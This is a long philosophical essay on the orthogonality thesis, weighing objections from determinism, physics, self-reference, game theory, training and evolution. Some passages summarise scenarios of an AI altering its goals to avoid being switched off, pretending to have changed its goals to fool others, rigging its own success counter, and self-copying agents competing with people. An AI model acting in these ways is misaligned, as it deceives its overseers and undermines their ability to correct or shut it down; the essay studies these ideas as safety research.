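The objection would also refute far more than the orthogonality thesis. People usually think a car's colour does not depend on its engine, because a manufacturer could paint a car any colour whatever engine it has. Suppose nobody ever paints a car with one particular engine orange. By the objector's reasoning, an orange car with that engine was never possible, so a car's colour does depend on its engine. The same reasoning would imply that any two properties depend on each other unless every combination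 of them occurs, and for most pairs some combination never does.

The same problem arises in engineering. Suppose an engineer calculates how a steel bridge and a concrete bridge would each bear the weight of a train, then decides to build the steel one. If only what happens is possible, the concrete bridge was never possible, and half of her calculations described something that could not exist, even though those calculations were part of the reason she chose steel.

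The same four steps would also show that a benevolent superintelligence was impossible if nobody ever builds one. And if somebody builds a brilliant sand counter next year, a determinist will conclude that the laws of nature and the early universe made it inevitable. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone predict which of these machines will be built.

### Choosing when only one thing will happen

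If determinism is true, only one bridge was ever going to exist, so it may seem that the engineer wasn't really choosing. The computer scientist Gary Drescher discusses this worry in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), a talk about machines that make choices, which he takes to include people.

Drescher imagines a computer program that simulates a world containing intelligent agents. The program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate everything that follows, so nothing in that world could turn out differently unless the program were different. One of the agents is standing between some fruit and the edge of a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left. Because it prefers fruit to falling, it moves right.

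Drescher holds that making a choice consists of working out what would happen if one took each action, and selecting an action by how desirable the results would be. He thinks an agent still chooses when its program has already settled the outcome, just as a computer still adds up a list of numbers when the total was never in doubt. An agent that chooses in this way will also do better than a fatalist that sees no point in doing anything in particular, so designers who wanted capable agents would build them to choose.

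The program guarantees that the agent never moves left, but the agent still has to consider what would happen if it did, and this is why it doesn't go over the edge. An engineer deciding what final goal to give a machine is in the same position. She cannot start by ruling out designs as impossible because nobody will build them, since she won't know which designs those are until she has decided.

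Drescher admits that his case rests on examples, and that a convincing version would need a theory of what "would happen if" means. His book *Good and Real* sketches computational models of this kind of reasoning. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) illustrates the difficulty of giving such a theory by asking what would have been different if you had blinked once more while reading a sentence. It is natural to say that the distant past would have been the same, and just as natural to say that the laws would have been. Under determinism the two answers cannot both be right, because that past and those laws together led to your not blinking.

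List (2022), in *Special-science counterfactuals*, describes two solutions. David Lewis suggested imagining a small miracle, meaning a local breach of the laws just before the extra blink. Others suggest keeping the laws and imagining slightly different initial conditions. The choice matters for the sand counter, because a world where a miracle puts it there breaks our laws and so shows only that it is logically possible. To show that it is physically possible, we would need a world that starts a little differently and obeys our laws throughout.

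The philosopher Barry Loewer holds that if someone had decided differently today, the past would have differed only in microscopic ways that no one could have noticed. Drescher illustrates how odd this is by asking whether the state of the universe a billion years ago was such that the laws of nature would lead to his right hand being up now. It was if he raises his hand, and it wasn't if he keeps it down. He doesn't cause or change anything in the past, but he thinks he has as much choice about that fact as he has about his hand.

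Not everyone will accept this way of talking, but a defender of the thesis needs only the claim that a history could start differently and obey the same laws. Such a history is physically possible, however much control people have over which history is theirs.

### Laws that allow only one history

So far, the defence has relied on the world being able to start differently. In *Strong Determinism*, the philosopher Eddy Chen (2022) defines a strongly deterministic world as one whose fundamental laws are compatible with exactly one complete history. Ordinary determinism allows any number of histories that start differently, but a strongly deterministic world could have started in only one way. The small world in which nothing changes has four possible histories. If we added a law that it must start with an agent of low intelligence and goal A, only one would remain, and the other three pairs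 of intelligence and goal would become physically impossible.

Adding a law that specifies the universe's exact state at one moment would make any deterministic theory strongly deterministic, but for a realistic universe that law would be extremely complicated. For N particles moving in three dimensions, it would have to list 6N numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. Chen does not think such a list would be a good candidate for a fundamental law, since we expect fundamental laws to be simple, so strong determinism is interesting only if simple laws can achieve it.

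Chen imagines a two-dimensional world where matter occupies exactly the points in the Mandelbrot set, and where the rule for the set is the fundamental law. The rule involves starting with zero, then repeatedly squaring the current number and adding a fixed number c. If c is −1, the results alternate between 0 and −1. If c is 1, they go 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing without limit. The set contains every c, including complex numbers, for which the results stay within some limit, and pictures of it show an endlessly intricate pattern. Chen's world would be complicated, but nothing in it could be different without breaking a very simple law.

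Under strong determinism, the objector's otherwise invalid step from "never occurs" to "physically impossible" becomes valid. In *Quantum physics, free will, and determinism*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, Chen says the natural logic for such a world is one in which anything true is also physically necessary. So if the actual laws allowed only one history, and it contained no brilliant sand counter, a brilliant sand counter would be physically impossible. If the same were true of a large share of the other combinations, the physical version of the thesis would be false.

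The logical version would survive. One could still describe a brilliant sand counter without contradiction, and Chen says that the laws could have been different in the sense of metaphysical possibility, so he doesn't regard the one history as the only one conceivable. Strong determinism neither supports nor undermines the statistical version, which depends on which systems people actually build. A strongly deterministic history could show any correlation between intelligence and goals, or none.

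The strong form is harder to assess because it concerns how difficult it would be to make agents that perhaps nobody makes. On the standard account, we evaluate an "if" statement about something that didn't happen by looking at the possible worlds in which it did. If only one world is possible, there are no such worlds, and every such statement is trivially true. It would be true that if engineers had built a sand counter it would have worked well, and also true that it would have failed at once. The strong form would not exactly be false, but engineers could learn nothing from it.

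Chen knows this result is awkward and suggests some ways around it. One is to compare similar parts of the universe instead of whole universes. Even if everything can go only one way, the many computers in the universe run different programs. Another is to consider states that the laws forbid. Either approach would let an engineer sensibly ask what a machine would do with a different goal. But it would also bring back something very like the physical version of the thesis, as a claim about what computers and brains can do in various circumstances, not about alternative histories of the universe.

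In the discussion on Leiter Reports, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane asked Chen why physical possibility should be the kind that matters. There are many kinds, and whether the world could have been otherwise depends on which one we mean. Chen replied that we rely on physical laws to get around in the world. If they imply that a person close to the sun would certainly die, it is rational to keep away, even though survival is logically possible. This is a good reason for people concerned about AI to care about more than logical possibility. But the laws are useful in this way because they apply to the trip to the sun that we decide not to take, so a kind of possibility that excluded every untaken trip would be a poor guide.

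### Chen's example and the missing sand counter

Chen's one realistic example of strong determinism uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of a multiverse. In the standard version, the multiverse could have started in many different quantum states. To explain why ice melts and gases spread out, physicists can add a law that restricts the starting state to a range of very orderly ones, but this still leaves infinitely many.

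Chen replaces the range with a single state. In quantum mechanics, a mathematical object called a density matrix can describe a system whose exact state is unknown, by spreading evenly over all the states it might be in. He proposes that the universe itself started out as a density matrix of this kind and was not secretly in one of the states it covers. The formula is

Ŵ₀ = I_PH / dim ℋ_PH

Here ℋ_PH is the space that contains the orderly starting states, I_PH is the operator that picks out that space, and dim ℋ_PH is the space's number of dimensions. Dividing by dim ℋ_PH makes the total equal 1. The formula is as simple as the law it replaces, and it allows exactly one starting state. A deterministic equation then fixes everything that follows, so only one multiverse is possible.

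But Chen explains, speaking loosely, as he says, that the branches of this single multiverse still include every history that the version with the added law would have allowed. In some branches Suzy throws a rock and a window breaks, and in others she doesn't throw it. If ordinary quantum physics allows a brilliant sand counter to arise from one of those orderly starting states, some branch presumably contains one. So this multiverse doesn't give the objector a world where the strange combinations never occur, because a great many of them occur in its branches.

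A strongly deterministic theory without branches would help the objector more, but Chen doesn't offer an example that is both realistic and simple. He notes in *The Wentaculus* (2022) that his proposal allows more than one history when combined with Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory in which particles have definite positions and each measurement has one outcome. The proposal would fix the initial quantum state but not the particles' starting positions. Someone might still find a simple law that fixes those too.

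No experiment could show that our world is strongly deterministic, because Chen's theory makes the same predictions as rivals without strong determinism. An objector who relied on strong determinism would have to argue for it from simplicity or some other theoretical virtue, and would also have to show that the one history it permits leaves out the combinations in question.

### If nothing at all could have been different

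A more extreme objector could say that the laws could not have been different. Necessitarianism is the view that whatever is true is necessarily true, and people often attribute it to the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. Chen cites a passage from the *Ethics* in which Spinoza writes that God could not have produced things in any other manner or order. If necessitarianism is true, a combination that never occurs is metaphysically as well as physically impossible.

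Whether this would also defeat the logical version depends on what kind of necessity the necessitarian claims. Many philosophers think that water has to be H₂O, though "water is not H₂O" doesn't contradict itself as "some bachelors are married" does. If the absence of brilliant sand counters were necessary only in this way, the description of one would still be free of contradiction, which is all that the logical version requires. To defeat it, the necessitarian would have to claim that this description, and that of every other combination that never occurs, contains a hidden contradiction. Presumably the number of grains of sand on Boracay would then be a matter of logic, and one could in principle work it out without observing the island.

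This position is coherent, but determinism gives no reason to hold it. A true statement cannot also be false, but it might have been false, so being true does not make it necessarily true. Swartz uses the argument that a true statement cannot be false, and is therefore necessarily true, as another example of the mistake about Paul's sons.

### The machines that people will actually build

The objector's best reply is that people will only ever meet the minds that exist, even if many kinds of strange minds are possible. If no superintelligence that is indifferent to human beings ever exists, none will harm anyone, even if the laws of nature would have allowed one.

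This is correct, and it is a good reason not to treat the thesis as a forecast. But the objector is no longer arguing that the thesis is false. The question is now which systems people will make, and determinism doesn't help answer it. Esfeld gives the example of a coin toss. Classical mechanics fixes every result, but nobody knows the initial conditions well enough to calculate it. We expect about half of a long series of tosses to be heads, as we would if the coin were truly random. People trying to predict what advanced AI systems will want similarly have to estimate probabilities, whether or not determinism is true.

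What happens can also depend on what people think is possible. The agent in Drescher's simulated world never falls off the cliff, but that doesn't mean it had no reason to worry about falling. If nobody ever builds a dangerous superintelligence, that may be partly because engineers took the possibility seriously and avoided the designs that would have led to one.

To support the claim that harmful combinations will not occur, the objector needs evidence about how real systems come to have their goals, and counting existing systems would not provide it. Suppose researchers ran the small world with four kinds of agent many times and saw only highly intelligent agents with goal A. This could be because high intelligence turns every agent to A, or because the agents never change and all of these started with A. Seeing more agents that started with A would not help the researchers tell which explanation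 is right. They would need to start some highly intelligent agents with goal B and see whether they kept it.

The same is true of AI. If developers train similar systems on similar data for similar purposes, the systems may end up with similar goals because they started out alike. A more informative test would be to train systems towards many different goals, make them more capable, and check whether those goals last. If the systems drifted towards the same few harmless goals wherever they started, the objector would have good grounds for optimism, at least about systems of that kind. If they mostly kept the goals that training had given them, including unintended ones, then which goals training tends to produce would matter a great deal.

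## Goals that physics or self-reference makes impossible

Determinism alone doesn't rule out any combination of intelligence and goal, but a particular law might. In the small world with four kinds of agent, one rule changed every highly intelligent agent's goal to A. Several writers have proposed real limits on what an agent can want, some based on physics and others on the fact that an agent is part of the world it acts on.

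Such a limit counts against the orthogonality thesis if it tightens as intelligence rises. Suppose no agent of any kind can have goal X. Bostrom's graph then loses a line that runs from the dullest agents to the most brilliant, but nobody can infer from an agent's intelligence which of the other goals it has. Now suppose dull agents can have goal X and brilliant ones cannot. Becoming more intelligent would then cost an agent its goal, which is what the thesis denies. (The test has a limit of its own. If every agent had to choose from the same two or three goals, "more or less any final goal" would be false at every level of intelligence.)

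### Goals too large to store

Armstrong leaves out goals that are too big to write down, which can be nearly all of them. Suppose the world could turn out in 100 ways, and a goal marks each one as good or bad. There are 2^100 such goals. An agent with 50 bits of memory for its goal can represent only 2^50 of them, or about one in a million billion. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a function rating every possible state of the real universe's particles would have to cover more than a googolplex of arrangements. A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, so no machine could store a separate rating for each one.

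Nearly every goal in this mathematical sense is therefore impossible for any agent to have. These goals follow no pattern, and nobody could state any of them, while "Count the grains of sand on Boracay" rates the same arrangements by a short rule. The limit also applies to every agent, and it usually restricts less intelligent agents the most.

A more capable agent might need a simpler goal in one situation, when its memory is fixed and its knowledge and planning leave less space for the goal. An engineer could usually fix this by adding memory.

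### Wanting to be stupid

Bostrom and Armstrong both allow that goals referring to the agent's own intelligence are an exception to the orthogonality thesis. For example, a highly intelligent agent that wants to be stupid and can alter itself will not stay intelligent, although an unintelligent agent can keep the same goal forever.

Even so, it excludes less than it seems to. In the comments on *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggests that an agent with goals about its own mind would still have reason to build a separate machine of unlimited intelligence. For example, an agent that wanted to stay simple could build a brilliant servant to keep it that way. The servant's goal would concern its maker's intelligence, not its own, so the servant could pursue it without becoming less intelligent.

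### A network that cannot learn to fail

The post's author, lsusr, thinks self-reference creates a much broader exception. The argument began in the comments on an earlier post, *Beyond Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train a neural network by giving it examples, measuring the error (the gap between its output and the output they wanted) and adjusting its internal weights to reduce that error. According to lsusr, this method could teach a network to play chess or even take over the world, but it could not teach the network to maximise its own error, because that would be a contradiction.

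Engineers can't make a network that succeeds in its training by failing at that training, though they can make one that is bad at arithmetic. Suppose they train a network to answer 5 when the question is 2 + 2. Once it answers 5, its training error is small, because that is the answer they trained it to give.

More generally, lsusr says that with enough data a network can learn any reasonably behaved function from inputs to outputs, but not necessarily a function that takes itself as an input. A network that acts on the real world is part of that world, which creates a similar circularity. lsusr concludes that the orthogonality thesis cannot hold without restriction for such networks.

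A reader replied that such limits do not depend on intelligence. No agent, whether it has ten connections or a trillion, can aim to maximise the error that its training minimises, or to get less of what it prefers on the whole. The reader grants that the thesis in its strongest form has some exceptions, such as agents that prefer to behave unintelligently, but does not count these limits among them. The reply is convincing about the error example, because no network could have had that goal in the first place, so intelligence is not what rules it out.

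The earlier post also claims that a system built to minimise surprise cannot have just any goal. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) responds to a similar claim by another writer, arguing that minimising prediction error is one objective among others and so an example of the orthogonality thesis.

### An agent inside the world it models

One argument in the later post does depend on intelligence. lsusr accepts the thesis for a chess program, which acts on a world that does not include the program itself. But a powerful AI that acts on the physical world has to include itself in its model of that world. Such an AI might have a world model that predicts what will happen, a value function that rates the results, and a search function that looks for actions with highly rated results.

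The world model sits in hardware that the AI can tamper with. A capable search function might find that the easiest way to get a high rating is to make the model show success, which is called wireheading. To prevent this, lsusr argues, designers have to add "don't break the world model" to the value function. So if a sufficiently powerful AI is to optimise the world and not just its own readings, it must have this value, whatever its other values. A reader objected that the circularity placed no limit on intelligence. In reply, lsusr said that the limit was on values and applied only once the AI was intelligent enough.

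If that is right, the restriction does tighten. But an AI could protect its world model without valuing it for its own sake. As another reader points out, anyone who wants to do something difficult has reason to want an accurate model of it, just as a carpenter keeps her saw sharp because she wants to cut wood. A footnote in the post fits this view better than lsusr's own, because it allows that an AI about to die need not care that its model will die too. An AI that valued its model only as a tool would stop caring about it once it had no further use for it, but a final goal would not lapse for that reason.

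A further reply is that an AI can be highly intelligent whether its goal is to maximize the reading on its own paperclip counter or the number of real paperclips. If the goal is a high reading, a weak AI will make paperclips, while a strong one may rig the counter. Both have the same goal, and the strong AI is just better at achieving it. If the goal is real paperclips, the AI will use its current, undamaged model to assess a plan for rigging the counter, see that the plan produces few paperclips, and reject it.

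The example is still worrying for engineers, because they could try to give an AI the goal of making real paperclips, mistakenly give it the goal of a high count, and not find out until it was capable of cheating. If goals about the real world always needed extra safeguards that goals about a counter did not, that would also be some evidence against the strong form of the thesis. But the argument assumes a design with separate parts for modelling the world and seeking goals, and another reader notes that nobody has identified such parts in well-known large neural networks.

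### Changing a goal to win trust

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that gives up its goal partly because it is intelligent. At first it cares only about paperclips and is less intelligent than a person. It makes itself more intelligent to make more paperclips, and then realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it, because it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

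Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a 10% chance of staying on if it keeps its goal, and would make 1,000 paperclips if it stayed on. It can expect to make 100. With a new goal, it would have a 90% chance of staying on but would make only 500 paperclips, so it can expect to make 450. The maximiser would therefore change its goal, because its old goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Later the AI also gives weight to human flourishing, and it makes its code easier to read so people can check that the change is real. By the time it is able to turn everyone into paperclips, its goals no longer favor doing so.

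Miller and colleagues say that an AI will usually have reason to change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve the old one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. The new goals need not be kind. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one visibly hates getting less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. A paperclip maximiser that expected to meet enemies might even make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

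The paper counts these cases against the orthogonality thesis because the change in goals depends on intelligence. A more intelligent AI will probably understand game theory better, so the goals it ends up with will depend on how intelligent it is. One could instead treat these cases as exceptions to the rule that agents try to keep their final goals, without rejecting the orthogonality thesis.

How much an AI changes its goals also depends on its surroundings. An AI far more powerful than anyone else does not have to worry about how others treat it, so according to the paper, the thesis applies to it in full. If it has a few powerful rivals, it will probably change its goals somewhat. The extreme case is a crowd of AIs that have the same technology, do not coordinate, and compete for the resources they need to survive, where even a slight disadvantage is fatal. Let p be the share of an AI's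 utility function devoted to influencing other agents, leaving 1 − p for everything else it cares about. If a higher p always brings more resources, an AI with p = 0.6 will lose out to one with p = 0.7, which will lose out to one with p = 0.8, until p is close to 1 for all the survivors. They might end up with nearly the same utility function, although a stable mixture of aggressive and passive AIs is also possible.

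To say what this refutes, the authors distinguish two readings of "can freely vary". (Their "strong" reading is different from Yudkowsky's strong form.)

| Reading | Claim | Does the crowd of AIs refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | In any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. | Yes, because a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not keep its goal there |
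| Weak | For more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. | No, because it could keep its goal in a world without rivals |

Bostrom's claim about what is possible in principle needs only the weak reading, and so do the logical and physical versions of the thesis. The example matters more for the statistical version, because if people build AIs that have to win one another's trust, the more intelligent ones may come to want similar things.

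Even then, a more intelligent AI would not necessarily be more likely to change its goal. The paper notes that an AI would do better still if it could fool others into thinking it had changed its goal, and that those others would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. An unintelligent AI might not see the point of changing its goal, a more intelligent one might change it, and an even more intelligent one might only pretend to.

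### Goals that physics can define

Tegmark, a physicist, doubts that most of the final goals people discuss are well defined. Winning at chess is well defined because the game has fixed rules and ends. But a superintelligence's goal might concern the entire future of the universe. Quantum effects aside, he argues, a well-defined goal of this kind would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. Time may not have an end, and particles that reached the right arrangement earlier would typically not stay in it.

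This is too strict a requirement for a goal, because an agent can choose between two plans if its goal ranks their results, even if the goal does not specify a perfect universe. For example, a sand counter can prefer a more accurate count to a less accurate one without any view about distant galaxies.

Tegmark's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose people program an AI to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Once it understands human beings completely, it discovers that there are no souls. Its goal refers to nothing, and Tegmark suggests that the same could be true of other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

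The goal is flawed whatever the AI's intelligence, but only an intelligent AI finds the flaw, so this restriction does tighten as intelligence increases. A less intelligent AI could go on promoting church attendance indefinitely, while a highly intelligent one would have to do something else.

How far this damages the thesis depends on how many goals rest on mistakes of this kind. An old goal often remains usable after someone learns a deeper theory. Someone who wants to watch the sunrise can still want to after learning that the earth turns. "Grain of sand" has vague edges, but an engineer could define it by size and composition, and that definition would still work however much physics advanced. Tegmark lists quantities that an AI could probably define in terms of particles and try to maximise, including the fraction of all matter that is *E. coli* bacteria, the universe's capacity for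 computation, and the AI's own ability to predict the future. He does not think any of these naturally stands out as the right one. He worries that goals of this sort, the only ones we can program that are sure to stay well defined, may not include human survival.

So if his argument did narrow the range of goals, it would mainly rule out goals about souls and meaning, and the *E. coli* maximiser would still be possible. That would give little support to the hope that intelligence would make an AI kind.

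Tegmark also suspects that intelligence makes agents more likely to change their goals, since people often change theirs as they grow wiser. For example, evolution shaped us to pass on our genes, and we kept using contraceptives even after we understood this. But he explains that people feel loyal to their emotional preferences and never felt loyal to the genetic goal. If so, people who use contraceptives are still pursuing what they wanted before. The analogy is a good reason to worry that an AI will not adopt the goal its designer intended, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would abandon a goal it had adopted.

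### Keeping options open

One quantity on Tegmark's list comes from *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013), which suggests that adaptive behaviour may arise when a physical system tends towards states that leave many futures open. This proposal might seem to give all intelligent agents the same goal.

Physicists use entropy to measure, roughly, how many detailed arrangements are compatible with what they can observe, and a system tends to move towards higher entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer apply the same idea to possible futures. For a present state X, consider every path the system could follow over the next τ seconds. The causal path entropy is

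S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

where k_B is a physical constant and the integral runs over all the paths. If eight paths are equally likely, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08, times k_B. If only two are, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, times k_B. The proposed force pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

T_c sets how strong the push is, and τ how far ahead it looks.

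They simulated the force in four simple systems. A particle in a box moved to the middle, far from the walls. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. In a puzzle based on tests of tool use in animals, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it and freed a third disc inside. In the last, two discs pulled on a string together and brought an object within reach. The paper says these results suggest a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour.

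This would not help someone who objects from determinism, because the force vanishes if the system and its environment are both deterministic. One might still use the principle to reason under uncertainty in a deterministic world. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the principle as a claim about what we know of where a system is going.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the formula does not explain even the simplest simulations. If time passes in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropy added at each step. In these systems that amount depends only on the random noise, which is equally strong everywhere, so every starting point has the same path entropy. The path entropy therefore rises in no direction, and the force is zero. Walls do not change this, because a path that bounces off one is the mirror image of a path that would have gone through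 it. Kappen allows that the objection might not apply to the disc puzzles if part of the system is hidden from view, but says it does apply to the particle in the box and the pole. If time is continuous, the entropy becomes infinite, and fixing this requires a further choice that the original paper does not specify.

Another physicist, Canessa (2013), writes in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)* that the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths is "only partially true". Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis also attacked the work in the *New Yorker*, but according to the blog post *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), they were mainly responding to claims Wissner-Gross made outside the paper, especially in a video for his start-up.

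If the critics are wrong and the force works as proposed, it would show that a system can behave intelligently by keeping its options open. But agents with many different final goals would keep their options open as a means to those goals. The sand counter would seek money and spare parts because it does not know what it will need, and so would a machine whose goal is to cure diseases.

One could test whether an agent values open options for their own sake by offering it a way to achieve something else that would close them. A chess player who has kept her pieces mobile will still play checkmate when she can, although it ends the game. An agent that cared only about the number of available moves would avoid checkmate and keep playing. In an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross says that the best Go programs choose the move that preserves the greatest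 fraction of possible wins. But to count wins, a program needs a standard for winning other than the number of open futures.

In the same interview, Wissner-Gross does suggest a link to final goals. He says it is "conceivable" that an AI that repeatedly improved itself would change until it was devoted to maximising its future possibilities. If this happened regardless of the AI's original goals, it would be the kind of restriction the objector needs. But he gives no argument that it would happen, and an AI that wanted to count sand would have a reason to avoid this change, since an agent that never gave up an option might never start counting.

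More recently, *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argued that systems that violate certain physical conditions for sustained intelligence cannot remain stable, "regardless of their specified objectives". If so, a brilliant sand counter and a brilliant doctor would both have to meet those conditions to keep working.

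## Which motivations evolution and training produce

Part of the objection from determinism holds. Every motivation has causes, and these causes make some motivations common and others rare. Animals that care about food and offspring are common because natural selection removed the ones that didn't, and no animal has evolved that cares only about counting sand. AI systems get whatever motivations they have from training, which also makes some motivations more likely than others. If the processes that produce intelligence usually produce certain goals along with it, a highly intelligent agent that cares only about counting sand may be possible but never exist.

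This affects which systems people will build without limiting which ones they could build. Of the four versions of the thesis, it is most likely to undermine the statistical one. It could also undermine the strong form if training makes some goals much harder to produce than others.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* suggests asking how probable a set of values is, given the conditions in which an agent develops. The commenter imagines agents who know only a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Such agents might all come to value cooperation. Equally clever agents in a different game might come to value something else.

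Intelligence and values can therefore be correlated even if intelligence doesn't determine values. The most intelligent agents might share a goal only because they all started with it, as in the small world with four kinds of agent.

### If only one route leads to superintelligence

Defenders of the thesis sometimes describe a simple machine that lists possible actions, predicts their results and picks the best one by some standard. They argue that it would be strange if people could build this machine for one standard but not for any other. In an online discussion of this argument, one commenter replied that perhaps no machine of this kind will work well, and that the only practical way to build a superintelligence might be to breed it by simulated evolution or to copy the smartest people's minds into computers and let them improve themselves. The commenter said that either method could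 severely limit the superintelligence's goals, and that attempts to build general planning tools might get nowhere until a superintelligence already existed. Another commenter added that the simple machine's way of trying out actions is so wasteful that it would be worse than a housecat at many tasks, even with enough computing power to run a superintelligence.

This possibility does not contradict Bostrom, whose footnote about practical difficulty allows for it. The limit might also be temporary, because the first superintelligence could build the planning tools that people could not, and give them other goals. The scenario looks less likely now than it once did, because companies already sell systems that plan for many purposes, and they build these systems by training neural networks rather than by breeding programs or copying brains. The remaining question is how much training limits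 a system's goals.

### What flexibility costs

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge gives a reason why training might tie an agent's abilities to its goal. The post is about whether a single agent could switch between arbitrary goals while it runs, not whether people could build an agent for any goal they chose.

An agent that can do this keeps its world model, reward function and planner separate, so an engineer can replace the reward function without changing the rest. But planning from scratch takes a lot of computation. A delivery robot that has to choose among three turnings at each of ten junctions has 3^10, or 59,049, routes to compare. A robot that has learned the way to the bakery by trial and error only has to remember ten turnings. This takes much less computation, but the robot can't use those turnings to deliver a parcel to the hospital.

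Developers can reduce the resources a system needs even further by letting it learn only what matters for its reward. Millidge's example is the original work on deep Q-learning, a method of training networks by reward. A delivery robot trained this way might never learn where the hospital is, and a new reward function would not supply that information. Full flexibility is therefore one end of a trade-off, not the default or the ideal. Depending on how steeply the required resources rise with flexibility, the future might contain a few very general systems or a huge number of specialised ones.

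Some readers objected that the thesis is about which agents are possible, and Millidge agreed to look for a better name, such as "well factoredness". The argument does not show that any particular goal is especially hard to learn. If the robot had learned the way to a casino at the same distance, it would have needed just as many turns. An agent with a trivial goal also still needs a lot of knowledge. To count sand well, for example, it has to learn about tides, machinery and money.

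One reader infers from the argument that it will be easy to give a system goals close to its training. A system trained to chat would then readily take up friendly banter but not power-seeking, while the reverse would be true of a system trained to win long games. This reader expects it to become harder to give AI systems safe goals as companies move from chatbots to agents that plan far ahead. Another reader thinks that models trained on human text can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have. On either view, a system's abilities and goals would be related because the same training produced both, but the combination would not necessarily be safe.

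### Desires that nobody wrote

According to Bostrom, an extremely intelligent agent could still pursue a strange goal if it had a strong enough standing desire for it. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, another LessWrong post, objects that developers cannot simply write a desire into an AI. They train it and take whatever develops, just as they get the best chess programs by having them play many games instead of writing down rules. The post argues that a system that learned to reason well about everything else would probably reason well about value too, and would give up a pointless goal, since people have reasoned their way out of some of the instincts that evolution gave them. It estimates the chance that the thesis is true at about 50%.

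Much of this depends on the controversial premises about moral facts that Häggström lists, but one can assess the point about training separately. A desire can be strong even if nobody designed it. Nobody wrote hunger into the human brain, yet few people can reason themselves out of it. The chess programs are a poor example for the author, because training made them far better at chess without giving them any goal besides winning. If developers cannot write a desire for paperclips into an AI, they cannot write in kindness either, and the author accepts that an AI would be easier to make safe if they could.

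The post quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis has to stop believing that education makes people morally better. One commenter answers that knowledge improves people who already have some moral goals. A child who learns that theft hurts its victims may stop stealing, but a psychopath who learned the same thing would carry on.

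Another commenter says that the thesis is obviously true in principle but that its practical version is obviously false, because some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier to build than others. This seems right, but an optimist still has to show that the easy combinations include high intelligence with good values.

### Values from evolution

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen starts from how animals make decisions. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste is both a prediction and a judgement of value. The animal does not first form a neutral picture of the world and then check it against its goals. Heylighen calls mechanisms like this taste vicarious selectors, a term from Donald Campbell, because they stand in for natural selection. In people they include pain, hormones, learned associations and social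 norms, and no single utility function combines them.

Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs something similar because it can't examine everything that might be relevant, which is known as the frame problem. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible games. A language model writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible answers. It can't examine them all, so it needs a sense of which are worth considering. Language models learn this from human writing, and according to Heylighen they learn human values with it. If someone asks such a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it won't suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that suggestion plausible.

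This shows that an intelligent system needs a filter, but not that the filter has to contain human values. Computers beat the best human chess players without examining 10^88 sequences of moves. They concentrate on promising moves, judged only by how much they improve the chance of winning. A paperclip maker would similarly need a way to pick out promising ways to make paperclips. Its plan would only have to be good enough to work, not the best possible.

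The point about language models is stronger, because it describes systems that people have built. Heylighen says it is highly unlikely that the texts these models learn from would include plans for murder. But crime novels often include such plans, and a model that can continue any human text has learned how swindlers and tyrants talk as well as how kind people do. Whom it sounds like depends on the prompt and any further training.

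Heylighen also allows for an exception. Developers select today's models for being useful to people, so the models have faced no selection pressure to evolve a drive to survive. If people let AI agents copy themselves, and the copies varied, selection could favour the agents that spread fastest. These agents might compete with people for electricity, and their intelligence would make them more dangerous than a computer virus. So intelligent systems could have helpful or hostile values, depending on what people or nature selected them for, which fits the orthogonality thesis quite well.

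### Competition among AI systems

A different argument is that competition would eliminate any goal except survival or growth. According to *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an AI that makes useless paperclips will eventually lose to one that spends the same resources on getting better at existing. An AI's initial goal would therefore be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, and sooner or later something would change it.

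*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not lead to human morality, but doubts that such a crude goal would survive in a system that keeps improving itself and has rivals. Each time the system's understanding of physics changed, it would have to work out again what counted as a paperclip. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this extra work, so the paper expects systems devoted to becoming more intelligent to win.

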